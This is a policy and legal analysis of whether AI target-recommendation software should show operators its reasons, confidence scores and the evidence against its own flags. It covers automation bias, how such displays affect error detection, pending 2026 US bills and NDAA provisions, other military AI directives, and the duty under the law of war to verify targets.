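# Explanations and Uncertainty Disclosure for AI Target Recommendations

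## What targeting software shows its users and what disclosure would add

A target recommendation is a flag from military software that marks a person or object as a possible target, for a human to accept or reject. The software is a type of decision-support system, which analyses data and makes recommendations but leaves the decision to a person. Armed forces have used simple decision-support systems for decades, for example to help detect objects in the sky for air defence. Those systems followed rules written by programmers. Many newer systems learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and it is often hard to trace how a given input led to a given output.

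Lawmakers, humanitarian organisations and researchers have proposed that such software also show its operators why it flagged something, how likely the flag is to be right, and what evidence counts against it. Operators here are the analysts, targeting officers and commanders who review the recommendations. Supporters hope this information will help them catch more mistakes. It may, but a neat explanation may also make a wrong recommendation easier to accept, and a study that measures the wrong quantity cannot distinguish these two effects.

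Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, point out that an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack the civilian unless something prevents it. When a decision-support system makes the same mistake, known as a false positive, harm follows only if a person accepts the output as true and acts on it. They conclude that efforts to reduce the risk from decision-support systems have to focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard wrong outputs. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, caution that the word "support" implies that the software strengthens the person's judgement, when in many reported cases it appears to do the opposite.

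### The path of a recommendation

A recommendation begins with a legal judgement, usually made without software, about which classes of people or objects a force may lawfully attack, such as all active members of a certain armed group. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, calls this step legal qualification and distinguishes it from classification, which determines whether a particular person or object belongs to such a class.

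Classification needs data such as satellite images, drone video, communications, biometric records and audio signals, and the volume can be very large. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that one US regional command's version of Maven, the American military's main targeting platform, drew on 179 distinct sources in 2024.

A model then turns the data into a label or a score. This is fairly intuitive for objects. A computer-vision model labels something in a video feed as a vehicle or a vessel, and a yellow box appears around it on the user's map. Classifying people is harder to picture because membership of an armed group is rarely visible. The model has to work from what Wolf calls proxy features, facts that do not make anyone a lawful target but tend to go together with being one. A uniform is the classic proxy, and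 a very good one in a conventional war. Where fighters wear none, a system can combine many weak proxies. In an invented example from Wolf with ten proxies, a person who shows all ten has a 90 percent probability of belonging to the armed group, and a person who shows nine has a probability of perhaps 80 or 75 percent, depending on which one is missing. Other features lower the probability. In a variant of the example, one such feature (Wolf suggests being female) reduces it from 90 percent to 0.1 percent.

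The software then recommends only the people or objects that score above a threshold. Media reports about the Israeli system Lavender described a rating from 1 to 100 and a threshold of this kind. Wolf uses these reports as an illustration without vouching for them, since the facts are in dispute. Where to set the threshold is a dilemma. Suppose that 99 percent of the people who match the full profile are members of the group, but only half of all members match it fully. A strict threshold then yields one false positive in every hundred recommendations and misses half of the real targets. A looser threshold finds more of the real targets but also flags more civilians. An operator who sees only the flag cannot tell whether the score cleared the threshold easily or by a single point.

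Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes commanders generating target lists by criteria such as radar station, missile battery or senior commander, then ranking the targets by strategic importance. Blanchard and Bruun observe that this ranking affects which potential targets the user sees and concentrates on. A display could fully explain why the software flagged the first target on the list without showing the operator why it ranked first or which potential targets fell below the threshold for inclusion.

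Wolf distinguishes two ways in which a person reviewing the item might catch a false positive. The first is to look at the same data that the software used. Re-creating the whole calculation is unrealistic in the time that military operations allow, so in practice this is a plausibility test, a judgment of whether the recommendation looks right. The second is to apply a further feature that the software did not take into account. This is close to independent verification, which means checking a recommendation against a source that the system did not use. An explanation can make the plausibility test quicker or sharper, but it cannot supply the outside source, because it is at most a guide to the data and the calculation that the software already had.

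When the target is a person, the attacker must also find them. Wolf points out that in older practice, a soldier who met someone face to face had to answer only one question, either whether this was a member of the group or whether this was the particular individual on the list. With software that scores people from stored data, both questions arise, first whether person X belongs to the class and later whether the figure at a certain address is X. The reasons for the score don't help answer the second question.

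Legal and collateral-damage checks should follow. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that humans must determine the lawfulness of the attacks they plan, decide upon or carry out, and that they remain accountable for that judgment. Software can help with parts of this. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, users of Palantir's targeting software can check for "collateral concerns" around a target, choosing the radius, the lists of protected sites and the number of checks. The lists can be out of date. A result that shows no concerns therefore depends on settings and data that the person reading it may not have chosen.

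A user of the Maven system can compare the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, and order the strike from the same interface. Rozouvan reported in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (2026) that parts of the process can run automatically, so that a person approves the target and the system connects sensor to weapon. The person approving the target then has to make most of the judgments that people used to make in a series of separate steps.

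### Reasons, confidence and contrary evidence

CSIS describes yellow boxes, a live map and a ranked choice of weapons, and does not mention any display of reasons or uncertainty. The software may still have one, but this description gives a fair idea of what users see now. Three additions are under discussion.

The first is an explanation, meaning whatever a system displays as its reasons for an output. For a score built from proxy features, this could be a list of the features that contributed most. For an image, it is often a saliency map (also called a heatmap), which marks the regions said to have most influenced the output. How these methods work and whether they reflect what the model did are separate technical questions.

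The second is a confidence score, a number that a system attaches to an output to express how likely it is to be right. The score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the outputs turn out right. A score next to a label normally covers only the classification. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review by a committee of the US National Academies, also lists uncertainty in the data (missing, stale or conflicting reports), in the projection of what will happen next, and in whether a course of action will achieve its aim. No score can remove the uncertainty in the situation itself. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) compares this to tossing a fair coin. A thousand tosses make an observer very sure that the chance of heads is one half, but they don't help the observer predict the next toss.

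The third is contrary evidence, information that counts against the recommendation. Wolf's tenth feature is an example, and so is a sensor report that conflicts with the others. Unlike a low confidence score, contrary evidence gives the operator something specific to check. A system may also produce a flag despite contrary evidence, because the supporting evidence outweighed it in the total. A display that listed only the strongest supporting features would omit the contrary evidence.

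HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by a German sensor manufacturer and a research institute, shows how this information might look on one screen. In its example, a submarine on a surveillance mission scans the horizon with its mast. Software finds three vessels and puts a box around each, with the distance, a label and a confidence score. Two are civilian. The third gets a red box and a warning because the software cannot determine whether it is civilian or military. Beside the scores, the warning describes the harm each possible mistake could do, either to the submarine or to civilians.

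The officer clicks to analyse the vessel, and the software logs the click so that investigators can later reconstruct who saw what. A second view shows a heatmap for each label, and a side panel explains what each label would imply. If the vessel is a fishing boat, a collision rule applies because it is close and heading for the submarine, but if it is a warship, the same range, course and speed suggest an attack. The heatmap for the military label highlights the bow. The officer zooms in, recognises a whaling harpoon, concludes that the vessel is a fishing boat, and orders the submarine to dive out of its way.

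To show that the idea is feasible, the white paper includes results for one real photograph of a whaling ship. The classifier gave 28 percent to "training ship", a rather civilian class, and 20 percent to "patrol boat", a military one. One heatmap traced the military score to the harpoon, and another traced the civilian score to the rigging. The display therefore contains a confidence score, a reason, and contrary evidence in the heatmap for the other label.

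This example illustrates the design but does not test it. The screens are schematic drawings, the photograph was chosen for the example, and no officer ever used the display to decide anything. The example also favours the design in two ways. First, the scores were low and close together, so a warning appeared. If the classifier had given the whaler 90 percent for "patrol boat", nothing on the screen would have prompted a second look, and operators most need help with errors of that kind. The paper suggests that the model had probably never seen a whaling ship in training, and Probasco and colleagues warn that models are prone to fail on material unlike their training data, in ways that operators do not always notice. Second, the officer knew what a whaling harpoon looks like. Digital zoom only enlarges the image that the software had already processed, so the officer needed that knowledge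 to resolve the case, although the heatmap helped by pointing to the right spot. To someone without that knowledge, a bright patch over what appears to be a gun would have been a good reason to believe the military label.

The submarine officer had time to click, compare and zoom, but operators in faster settings may not. The National Academies committee distinguishes display transparency, a real-time understanding of what a system is doing, from explainability, which looks back at the reasons for an output. The committee thinks explanations in fast military settings will mostly improve operators' general understanding of the system for future occasions, while operators will rely on the real-time display for the decision at hand.

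### Trust, reliance and caught errors

People who argue about disclosure often say that it "improves trust" or "improves decisions". Those phrases cover several different things.

Trust is the extent to which a person believes that the system's outputs are correct or useful. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting a recommendation and acting on it. The two can differ, as when an officer distrusts a system but approves its output because the queue is long.

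Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which the user acts on wrong guidance, from errors of omission, in which the user fails to act because no alert came. Giving reasons for a flag can help only with errors of commission, since an omission leaves no flag to explain. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject correct automated advice in favour of one's own judgement, can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and the crew overrode it.

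Error detection is the share of wrong recommendations that operators reject. Wolf calls this the detection rate for false positives and sees raising it as the human reviewer's purpose.

These measures can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, two equally skilled groups of operators review the same 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Only one group sees explanations.

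| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 90) | 80 | 88 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 10) | 6 | 9 |
| Wrong recommendations caught (of 10) | 4 | 1 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 84 | 89 |
| Error detection | 40% | 10% |

A decision is correct if the operator accepts a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one, so the first group made 80 + 4 = 84 correct decisions and the second made 88 + 1 = 89. By that measure the explanations worked. The second group also relied on the software more, accepting 97 recommendations compared with the first group's 86, and a questionnaire would very likely have found more trust. It showed less algorithm aversion, rejecting only 2 right recommendations compared with 10 in the first group. But it accepted nine of the ten wrong recommendations, while the first group accepted six.

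The arithmetic behind this is simple. Let $p$ be the share of recommendations that are right, $h$ the share of right ones that operators accept, and $d$ error detection. Overall accuracy is then

$$A = p\,h + (1-p)\,d.$$

With $p = 0.9$, one percentage point of $h$ counts nine times as much as one percentage point of $d$, so a modest gain on the many right recommendations can outweigh a large loss on the few wrong ones. If only half of the recommendations were right and the operators behaved exactly as before, explanations would lower their accuracy from about 64 percent to about 54 percent. Whether an experiment finds that a display helps or harms overall accuracy can therefore depend on how many wrong recommendations the researchers include.

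An operator who approved all 100 recommendations without reading them would be 90% accurate, more accurate than either group. Suppose a different display left acceptance of the right recommendations at 80 but helped operators catch 8 of the 10 wrong ones. Operators using it would be 88% accurate, one point lower than with the display under which they caught only one.

Error detection is not a sufficient measure by itself either. A user who rejects every recommendation catches every mistake but also rejects every correct recommendation, and each of those rejections may leave a missile battery free to fire. Any experiment should therefore be assessed for its effects on $h$ and $d$ separately.

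Neither question can be answered with trust scores. The National Academies review found that explanations can raise trust and create a risk of over-reliance even when they add no meaningful new information. Findings about aversion are evidence only about $h$. *Black Box Warfare*, a study with 2,015 Israeli military personnel whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), found that explanations reduced algorithm aversion. The second group in the table also shows less aversion.

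## What the laws and policy proposals would require

A legal duty to make software "explainable" can mean several things. The software might have to show an operator why it flagged a building before anyone decides to strike it. The armed forces might have to keep records that would let an inspector reconstruct the reasons months later. Or it might be enough that an engineer with the right clearance can explain how the system works. Only the first of these can help the operator reject a wrong recommendation, so the operative wording of each law or proposal matters more than its headings.

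The most specific texts are bills in the United States Congress. None was law in early December 2026, and any that fail to pass before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### The HALO Act

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act (S. 4697), in June 2026, a few months after the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets or courses of action". The bill defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets a human operator has already selected, and it includes weapons that cue possible targets to operators or rank them. A drone whose camera software proposes targets to its pilot clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether the bill covers a targeting platform such as Maven, which may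 not itself be a "weapon system". The word "recommend" suggests that the drafters wanted to include such platforms, but a Pentagon lawyer could still argue that the bill excludes them.

Section 3(d), whose heading includes the word "explainability", requires a system's designers to use technologies and data sources that are "available to, auditable by, and explainable to the greatest extent possible by relevant personnel" with the necessary clearance. The second "by" means that personnel must be able to explain the technology, but the software need not explain anything to them. The requirement also applies to the technology and its data, not to a particular recommendation. The "relevant" person could be a test engineer, in which case the officer looking at a flagged vehicle gains nothing directly from this clause.

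Section 3(e)(3) would require each system to give operators timely feedback on its status, "including regarding the quality and sufficiency of the data inputs relied upon", in real time or close to it. The clause does not limit this duty to what is feasible or practicable. If a recommendation rests on eight-month-old imagery or a single intercepted call, the operator should learn this before deciding. But the bill does not define quality or sufficiency, so a developer might try to comply with a green light marked "data OK". Even with good data, a classifier can still mislabel a sharp, recent photograph of a kind of ship that was not in its training data.

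Two more duties in the HALO Act relate to the reasons behind a recommendation. Interfaces, doctrine and training must require commanders and operators "to analyze the output", but the bill does not specify what they should analyse it with. The armed forces must also keep records of target selection data, "decision logic" and operator actions, in enough detail for a review after the engagement. These records could be very useful to an investigator, but they can help the person approving the strike only if the same logic also appears on the screen, which the clause does not require.

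Under the bill, operators receive feedback on data, but a "designated commander" is accountable for each engagement. The bill defines this commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the system. That officer must exercise ultimate judgement over the use of force, but section 3 does not separately entitle the officer to see why the software recommended a given target.

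Several of the bill's safeguards also depend on the risk of an "unintended engagement", which it defines as damage to persons or objects that operators "did not intend to be the targets". This definition covers a missile that veers off course, but it may not cover a strike on a house that the software flagged by mistake, because the operator who accepted the recommendation did intend to hit that house. A court or inspector might well accept the argument that the strike was still unintended because nobody meant to target a civilian family. Still, the drafters seem to have been thinking more of malfunctioning weapons than of mistaken recommendations.

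Before the Pentagon develops or fields an autonomous weapon, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must jointly verify that it meets a list of conditions, including that trained operators can readily understand the interface. Section 4(e) exempts semi-autonomous systems that cannot operate autonomously from this review. A system that only recommends targets would therefore have to meet the design rules in section 3, but the three officials would not have to verify that it did.

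### The Secure and Accountable Military AI Act

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* defines "high-consequence" applications by their use, not by whether they count as weapons. They include AI that supports lethal targeting decisions, "including intelligence fusion or target recommendation for lethal operations". An official no lower than an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve each application in writing before operational deployment. That official must ensure, as appropriate to the application, that the Department has tested it realistically, documented its known limitations and failure modes, and set up logs for later review.

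Section 4(c)(3) is the closest the HALO Act comes to requiring reasons for individual recommendations. It requires that the accountable decision-maker, or chain of decision-makers, have access to information "necessary to understand the basis for significant system outputs or recommendations", to the extent technically feasible.

How much this clause would change depends on its wording. It requires "access" rather than display, so a file available on request would probably count. It does not say when the information must arrive. Access can be shared across a chain of decision-makers, so it may be enough that a general's staff can obtain the basis of a recommendation, even if the analyst who reviews fifty flags in a shift cannot. Someone must also decide which recommendations are "significant". A defence ministry could comply by building a very good display or by changing almost nothing on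 the screen.

Section 4(c)(5) addresses uncertainty by calling for procedures for "elevating uncertainty, anomalous outputs, or significant incidents for further human review". This governs what people do once they notice a reason for doubt, but does not require the software to attach a confidence score, let alone a calibrated one. A system that displays no scores might give the operator nothing to escalate, and a wrong recommendation with a high score would go through without further review.

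One provision of the Gillibrand bill would require that decision-makers have the "authority and practical ability" to pause or override the application. The provision does not involve a display, but it bears on error detection because an operator who sees a good reason for doubt but lacks the time or standing to act on it will accept the recommendation anyway.

### The annual defence bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act nearly every year, so it is the most likely way for any of these ideas to become law. The House and Senate have written quite different provisions for 2027.

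Section 1647 of Senate Bill 4784, the Senate Armed Services Committee's version, would add a section on autonomous weapons and AI acquisition to the part of the US Code that governs the armed forces. The new section would set a policy of maximising the use of autonomy and AI as far as practicable while providing appropriate human oversight. Each autonomous weapon or AI capability would have to provide, "to the maximum extent practicable", "sufficient information regarding weapon system status and decision logic" for operators to understand, oversee and control its behaviour.

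Of the American texts, this one is the clearest that operators should be given the system's reasoning, but "decision logic" is ambiguous. It could mean the reasons for a particular flag, or a general account of how the system scores and ranks targets, which a training manual could supply. The stated purpose, control over "system behavior", favours the general reading. An operator who fully understands how the software works, and can switch it off at any moment, may still not know whether a building it has flagged is a command post.

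The Senate committee's bill also sorts systems into two levels by risk, with different tests for weapons and software. A weapon is in the higher level if its failure would pose a moderate to high risk to human life or safety. Other AI capabilities are in the higher level if they use data under certain privacy laws, or if their failure would severely affect the Department's ability to carry out the mission. The software test does not include civilian deaths, although the general clause that introduces the levels refers to civilian harm. If a system recommended a thousand targets, ten of which were family homes, and the mission still proceeded as planned, the system could stay in the lower level under the test's wording.

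Section 1647 would also require the Secretary of Defense to arrange regular proficiency assessments in manual target identification and to give operators a way to report concerns about a system's reliability or interface without fear of reprisal. The stated purpose of the assessments is to ensure that operators can carry on when autonomous systems fail. They may also help operators judge whether a recommendation looks right, which is hard to do for someone who can no longer identify a target unaided. Other sections of the bill cover the sourcing of AI outputs (1650) and human oversight of the use of force (1653).

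The House provision, by contrast, has a wide scope but specifies little about what the policies must contain. Section 1513, in the subcommittee text that the House Armed Services Committee published as part of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would give the Secretary a year to update the Pentagon's policies. The update must cover AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force", and the examples include target development and engagement recommendation. No other American text describes targeting software so exactly. The policies must contain "appropriate requirements for auditability, traceability, and accountability". The section does not list reasons, confidence scores or data quality among these requirements, so the Secretary could include them or decide that a good log is enough.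 The Pentagon would not have to suspend any operation while it writes the new rules, but it would have to report to Congress twice a year until the end of 2032, which would at least show what the Secretary had chosen.

Neither version has become law. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reported that the House committee approved its bill on 4 June after heated debates, including about the Iran war. The Senate committee reported its own bill on 15 June. According to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, the House passed its bill 216 to 212 on 22 July, with most Democrats voting against it because of the war. Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version a week earlier for the same reason. The House also arranged to attach a voter-identification measure that had already stalled in the Senate. On 15 October, Cooper and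 Burke (2026) compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, and at the start of December Congress was still weighing what the final act should contain. If the negotiators take the House approach, a future Pentagon directive will settle what operators see. If they take section 1647, the law itself will require that operators be informed, but only as far as is "practicable".

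A separate House bill from Representatives Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs would regulate how personnel check AI-generated targets, but not what the display shows. For five years, personnel would have to check these targets against a source that does not rely on AI, which comes close to making independent verification mandatory. Experiments would be needed to determine whether such checks catch more errors than explanations do.

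### Directives and principles outside Congress

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, in its 2023 version, already requires that trained operators can readily understand the interface of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon and that the interface gives transparent feedback on system status. It also asks for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. Section 3(d) of the HALO Act uses nearly the same wording but adds "to the greatest extent possible", so on this point the bill would write a slightly weaker version of existing policy into law. Its substantive addition is the feedback on data. The directive binds the Department, but the Secretary can rewrite it, and the deputy secretary can waive its senior review of autonomous weapons in cases of urgent military need.

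Britain's rules apply to more than weapons. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, implements a set of ethical principles from 2022. One of them is that AI-enabled systems, "and their outputs, must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals", with mechanisms for this built into the design. Because the principle covers outputs, it applies to individual recommendations, which section 3(d) of the HALO Act leaves out. Those responsible for each system must still decide what "appropriately" means and which individuals are relevant.

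NATO's principle of explainability and traceability, which the allies adopted in 2021, is looser. AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methods, sources and procedures, and through verification by NATO or by member states. Most of this happens before anyone uses the system. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, an American initiative of 2023 that more than fifty states have endorsed, is similar and is not legally binding. Its signatories agree that defence personnel should be able to audit the methods, data sources and documentation behind military AI. They also agree to train users well enough to reduce the risk of automation bias, which addresses the problem of users accepting wrong recommendations more directly than the declaration's transparency provisions do.

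A United Nations expert group in Geneva has been revising a draft text on lethal autonomous weapons for several years. The draft characterises these weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, which excludes software that recommends targets for a person to approve. The most widely discussed international rules on military AI would therefore barely cover explanations for target recommendations, however the negotiations end.

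The International Committee of the Red Cross has also made its strictest recommendation about autonomous weapons. In 2021 it called for a ban on those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For decision-support systems it asks mainly that humans make the legal judgements. Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), emphasise the need for users who can challenge outputs, as noted earlier. The 2025 report *AI for Military Decision-Making*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), stresses clear limits on what a system is for, thorough training, and measures against automation bias. All three institutions are concerned with whether the person can challenge the system, but they largely leave the design of the screen to others.

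### What an operator would see under each text

The table compares the provisions described above. A dash means that they contain no such duty, and quotation marks show the original wording.

| Text | Reasons | Confidence | Data quality | Contrary evidence | Binding force | Escape clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HALO Act | Staff able to explain the technology; logs of decision logic | — | Feedback to operators in real time | — | Bill | "greatest extent possible" for explainability, none for data; recommending systems skip advance review |
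| Gillibrand bill | Decision-makers' access to the basis of significant recommendations | Procedure for escalating uncertainty | — | — | Bill | "technically feasible"; "as appropriate" |
| Senate defence bill, sec. 1647 | Information on decision logic for operators | — | — | — | Bill, committee version | "maximum extent practicable" |
| House defence bill, sec. 1513 | Auditability and traceability only | — | — | — | Bill, subcommittee text | "appropriate", as the Secretary decides |
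| Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs bill | — | — | — | A non-AI check may uncover it | Bill | Ends after five years |
| Directive 3000.09 | Staff able to explain the technology | — | Staff able to audit data sources | — | Binds the Pentagon | Waiver of senior review for urgent need |
| UK principle in JSP 936 | Outputs "appropriately understood" | — | — | — | Binds the ministry | "appropriately"; "relevant" |
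| NATO principle | Applications "appropriately understandable" | — | — | — | Political commitment | "appropriately" |
| Political Declaration | Staff able to audit methods | — | Staff able to audit data sources | — | None in law | "should" |
| UN draft text | Outside scope | Outside scope | Outside scope | Outside scope | Draft | Covers only weapons that engage without human intervention |
| ICRC | Effects of autonomous weapons explicable | — | — | — | Recommendation | None: a ban if the test is not met |
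| SIPRI | Users able to challenge outputs | — | — | — | Recommendation | — |
| CSET | Training on the system and its limits | — | — | — | Recommendation | — |

None of these provisions requires a system to show the operator the evidence against its own recommendation. None requires a confidence score or addresses whether such scores are calibrated.

In a hypothetical case, software recommends an office building as an enemy command post, based on vehicle movements in six-month-old imagery and on intercepted calls. The database also holds a newer report that a clinic has opened on the ground floor, but the other evidence outweighs it. Under the HALO Act, the operator should learn that the imagery is six months old. The operator need not learn about the clinic, because the feedback concerns data "relied upon", and the software arguably did not rely on the report. Under the Gillibrand bill, the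 accountable commander could obtain the basis for the recommendation, which most naturally means the vehicle movements and the calls. Under section 1647 of the Senate committee's bill, the operator would have some account of how the system reaches its results. Under the House text, an inspector might find the clinic report in the log after the strike.

The Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs bill offers a better chance of finding the clinic, since somebody would have to consult a source other than the software. But that source might not mention the clinic, and the person checking would not know to look for one. In this case the system already had the decisive fact, so a rule requiring it to show the strongest evidence against each recommendation would have put the clinic on the screen.

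### Speed, secrecy and technical limits

Officers who object to detailed mandates often start with the time they would take. At a hundred recommendations a day, ten extra minutes of reading for each adds nearly seventeen hours of work. A ship's crew facing an incoming missile has no time for extra reading. The House text evidently takes this concern seriously. It calls for "operationally responsive" approval rules and "realistic and combat-effective" rules on operator intervention, and would let requirements vary with mission context and consequence. A neighbouring section of the same bill sets the goal of getting new AI models onto the Pentagon's general platforms within 30 days of their public release. That goal does not cover platforms built for a single mission, such as a dedicated targeting tool, but it indicates how fast the committee wants the Department to move.

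The objection about speed is strong for air defence but much weaker for a planned strike on a building, where analysts may work on a target for days. It is also stronger against long explanations than against short facts such as "Newest image: six months old", which takes a second to read.

Secrecy is a harder problem. A list of reasons reveals what the software looks for, and proxy features lose their value once an armed group learns which ones to avoid. Reasons can also expose an informant or an ally's interception methods to operators who don't need to know about them. The HALO Act addresses this by limiting its explainability clause to personnel with the necessary clearance. This protects the sources, but the person reviewing the recommendation may be unable to see the reasons. A partial remedy is to describe the evidence without revealing it, for example by giving the number, type and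 age of independent sources. For most recommendations, this would probably tell the operator a good deal.

The technical objection to requiring explanations is that nobody can fully explain some of these systems. Britain's Ministry of Defence acknowledged in 2022 that the "black box" nature of some machine learning makes it difficult to explain, and settled for being able to audit either the systems or their outputs. The Gillibrand bill requires explanation only "to the extent technically feasible", which perversely lets makers tell the commander less when their system is harder to explain. The ICRC's position on autonomous weapons reverses that incentive by making sufficient explanation a condition of use. Applied to target recommendations, that rule could exclude an opaque system that had proved more accurate than any explainable alternative, which is the main reason people who put tested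 reliability first would reject it.

The technical objection is strongest against requiring reasons, since an explanation of a complex model may not be faithful to what the model did. It is weak against requiring facts about the data, such as its age and number of sources, which a system can report without explaining the model. That may be why the data provision in the HALO Act needed no escape clause. For contrary evidence, the strength of the objection depends on the system. Software that adds up proxy features can show those that lower the score as easily as those that raise it, because both are already in the calculation. When a neural network classifies an image, however, a heatmap for the rival label has the same weaknesses as a heatmap for the preferred one. Technical limits can justify some flexibility, but they do not explain why none of the drafters asked for contrary evidence where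 it is easy to show.

A statute that prescribes a particular display would also lock it in before anyone knows whether it improves error detection, and amending a statute takes far longer than updating software. The House approach avoids this by leaving the content to policies that the Secretary can revise as evidence comes in. But a later Secretary could use the same freedom to remove a useful display because it slowed approvals, and Congress might learn of it only from the next semiannual report.

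## Arguments from the law of war and from tested reliability

The pending bills would add to the duties that any officer already has when acting on a target recommendation. Supporters of disclosure often argue that these existing duties already require it, because a commander cannot properly verify a target without knowing why the software flagged it. Opponents reply that soldiers have long relied on dogs and other aids whose workings they cannot explain, and that testing and training make such reliance responsible.

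### Verification, doubt and the reasonable commander

The rules come from the 1977 *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, usually called Additional Protocol I, a central text of the law of war, or international humanitarian law (IHL). The United States has not joined the treaty but accepts most of its targeting rules as customary law, which binds every state. Attackers may target only military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Software that correctly identifies a bridge on an enemy supply route has therefore addressed only the first condition.

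Articles 50, 52 and 57 apply when the facts are unclear. Under article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, and they must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. Under article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as homes and schools.

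According to *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006), the duty to verify requires attackers to use the most effective means reasonably available to them and, in case of doubt, to obtain more information before they attack. They need not be right every time or own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment, but an attack on mere suspicion breaks the law. Under the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the treaty, quoted in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (Voss, 2025), even "slight doubt" obliges those deciding on an attack to call for additional information.

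No legal text sets how much doubt rules out an attack, and *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) documents how far states and scholars differ. Britain's manual on the law of war gives a person the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial", and adds that this rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. In 2019, the Pentagon's manual denied that the presumption of civilian status was customary law, though it forbade attacks on merely speculative grounds. A 2023 revision dropped the denial and tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The ICRC's guidance on civilians who take part in fighting makes the standard depend on the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm that a mistake would cause. The law professor Geoffrey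 Corn has proposed a sliding scale borrowed from American rules on searches and arrests. Reasonable suspicion would be enough to attack enemy military equipment, but attacking a normally civilian building would require probable cause, and attacking a civilian who seems to be taking part in the fighting would require evidence that this is more likely than not. On such a scale, a confidence score that justifies a strike on one kind of target could be too low for another.

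Whatever the threshold, lawyers judge the decision to attack by the information available at the time, not by what came out later. One expert manual on air warfare sets the threshold at the amount of doubt that would cause a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances to hold back. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, stress that the test covers what a commander should have known as well as what the commander knew.

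### What a bare flag leaves out

Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, applies these rules to opaque software in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). Commanders must make an honest determination from the relevant facts, which is difficult if they do not know which facts led the software to flag a target. This is hardest with civilians who may be taking a direct part in the fighting, since their status depends on behaviour and context. Commanders must also verify targets, but they can hardly check a conclusion without knowing what information the software used and how it weighed that information. They must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of a strike. That advantage changes as the war goes on, and if the software has already built an estimate of it into a ranking, commanders cannot tell how.

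Schmitt and Schauss describe a test from another law professor, Adil Haque, that would allow an attack on a person only under two conditions. The evidence that the person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence to the contrary, and the supporting evidence must be reliable enough to justify forming a belief. A commander who sees only a flag cannot judge either condition. A confidence score helps with the first but not much with the second, since 90 percent from one old photograph looks the same on a screen as 90 percent from five fresh sources. Showing the age and number of the sources would help with the second. To judge the first, the commander also needs to see the contrary evidence.

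Voss, an intelligence officer in the US Air Force Reserve, points out that American intelligence analysts already have to supply most of this. A directive requires their reports to describe the quality of the sources, explain the uncertainties and consider alternative explanations. An analyst who handed a commander the single word "target" would violate it. If a software flag replaces the analyst's report, the commander gets less information than under the old procedure. This comparison slightly overstates what the old procedure provided, since the directive is policy rather than law of war, and Congress recently ordered annual training in it, presumably because analysts were not applying it well.

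Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute the usual answer that the software merely assists and a human decides. Using the reported Israeli systems as their case study, they argue that the software helps identify, select and nominate targets, and that this can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. The joint targeting cycle is the American and NATO procedure for planning strikes. Armed forces develop and prioritise targets in the second of its six phases and carry out strikes in the fifth, so the officer who approves a strike is considering a target that is already on the list.

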